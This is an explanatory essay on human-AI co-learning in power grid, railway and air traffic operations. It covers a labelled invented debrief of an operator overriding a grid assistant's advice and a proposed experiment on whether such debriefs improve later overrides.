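AI4REALNET is a European research project whose partners include electricity grid operators, the German and Swiss railways and Portugal's air traffic service. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) sets out the project's proposals for "co-learning", in which operators would improve their skills and their understanding of the AI by working with it, while the AI would adapt to their feedback.

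In the power grid, an assistant would recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines. On the railways, people and software would reschedule trains together after a disruption, each checking the other's plans. In air traffic control, software would propose when to split or merge airspace sectors and learn from supervisors' logged responses.

In these proposals, explanation is part of a learning cycle. The AI would explain the factors at work, prompt the operator to form a hypothesis, supply data for and against it, and let the operator test it safely. For example, a grid operator might suspect that cutting one power station's output reduces the load on a line more than switching does, and test this in a simulator. The AI could also show operators patterns in their own decisions, such as a habit of rejecting switching proposals late in a night shift.

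Railways look like the safest place to try this in live work. Signalling operates independently of rescheduling, so a bad plan can delay trains but should not make them collide. Dispatchers could therefore learn from real mistakes with tolerable consequences.

Having the AI learn from operators is riskier because people sometimes override sound advice, as in the heart-drug example from Singh and colleagues. Before engineers use an override as training data, someone needs to establish who was right and why the person overrode the advice.

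Researchers have built open-source simulators for all three fields and a prototype assistant that displays the network's state, a timeline, alerts and recommendations. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that there are limited real-world examples of co-learning and limited evidence on how transparency affects operators' response times, workload and situation awareness. They report no experiment on whether operators learned anything.

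### A debrief of an overridden recommendation

Suppose a power company adapts AAR/AI to review its operators' own overrides. The following case and its figures are invented.

At 14:00, an assistant forecast that rising wind power would push the flow on a line above its 500-megawatt limit, to 560 megawatts, by 14:40. Above the limit, protective equipment could disconnect the line. The assistant recommended changing the connections at a substation, which would move 80 megawatts to another line at no cost. The display showed the wind forecast and the predicted flow with the change (480 megawatts) and without it (560), and it listed the substation's circuit breakers as "available".

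The operator saw all of this. She also knew that a maintenance crew had telephoned at 13:30 to report that one of those breakers had been slow to move, which was not in the assistant's data. At 14:03 she rejected the recommendation and ordered a power station to reduce its output, which would take 70 megawatts off the line after twenty minutes and cost €6,000.

The wind rose less than forecast, and the flow peaked at 440 megawatts. Without action it would have reached about 510, so the alert was justified. With the assistant's plan it would have peaked at about 430 if the breaker had worked. The crew replaced the breaker the next morning without testing it, so nobody can know whether it would have worked.

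The facilitator begins with a record that stops at 14:03 and asks the operator what she expected to happen and why. They look at the outcome, the cost and the assistant's log only after she has answered. The log shows that "available" came from a database last updated at 06:00.

The override was reasonable given what she knew. Neither the good outcome nor the €6,000 proves whether it was necessary or a mistake. But she decided sooner than she had to. Mussi and colleagues define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. The deadline was 14:40 and the action needed 20 minutes, so her last time to decide was 14:20. She had another 17 minutes to call the crew and ask how slow the breaker was.

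The lesson about the task is therefore that she should work out the deadline for deciding before she chooses, and use any spare time to check the doubtful fact. The lesson about the AI, which every operator on the roster needs to know, is that "available" means available at the last database update.

Engineers should display the time of that update and let operators mark a breaker as doubtful, so that the assistant recalculates. They should not train the assistant to avoid switching at this substation, because the advice was sound for a working breaker.

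An instructor could test whether the operator has learned by giving her new simulated cases a month later. In some, a different entry would be out of date, such as whether a power station is running. In others, all the data would be current. If she rejects the assistant's advice in both kinds of case, she has learned to distrust it without learning where it fails.

### The missing evidence on override feedback

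There is no direct evidence that such debriefs improve later overrides. Participants in the StarCraft experiment reviewed an AI's decisions, not their own responses to them. Those in the nutrition experiments got feedback on their own answers, but the AI gave them nothing to override. The 61 studies of after-action reviews were about human performance.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals review AI failures case by case, as they do with deaths and complications, but nobody has yet tested the scheme prospectively. The paper warns that reviewers may lack the logs, the prompts or even the version of the model, particularly when a vendor controls the tool. Near misses are also more likely to reach a review if the clinician recognised that AI played a part, so reviewers would see few of the errors that clinicians accepted without noticing.

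An experiment to fill the gap would randomly assign operators to debriefs of their own overrides and acceptances, or to the same amount of ordinary simulator practice, and test both groups on new cases some months later. Suppose debriefs raise the share of wrong recommendations that operators catch from 40 to 55 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this increase, researchers would need responses to about 170 wrong recommendations in each group. Twenty operators per group could provide these if each saw nine wrong recommendations, or somewhat more because one person's responses tend to resemble each other. The researchers would also have to count the correct recommendations that each group rejected.
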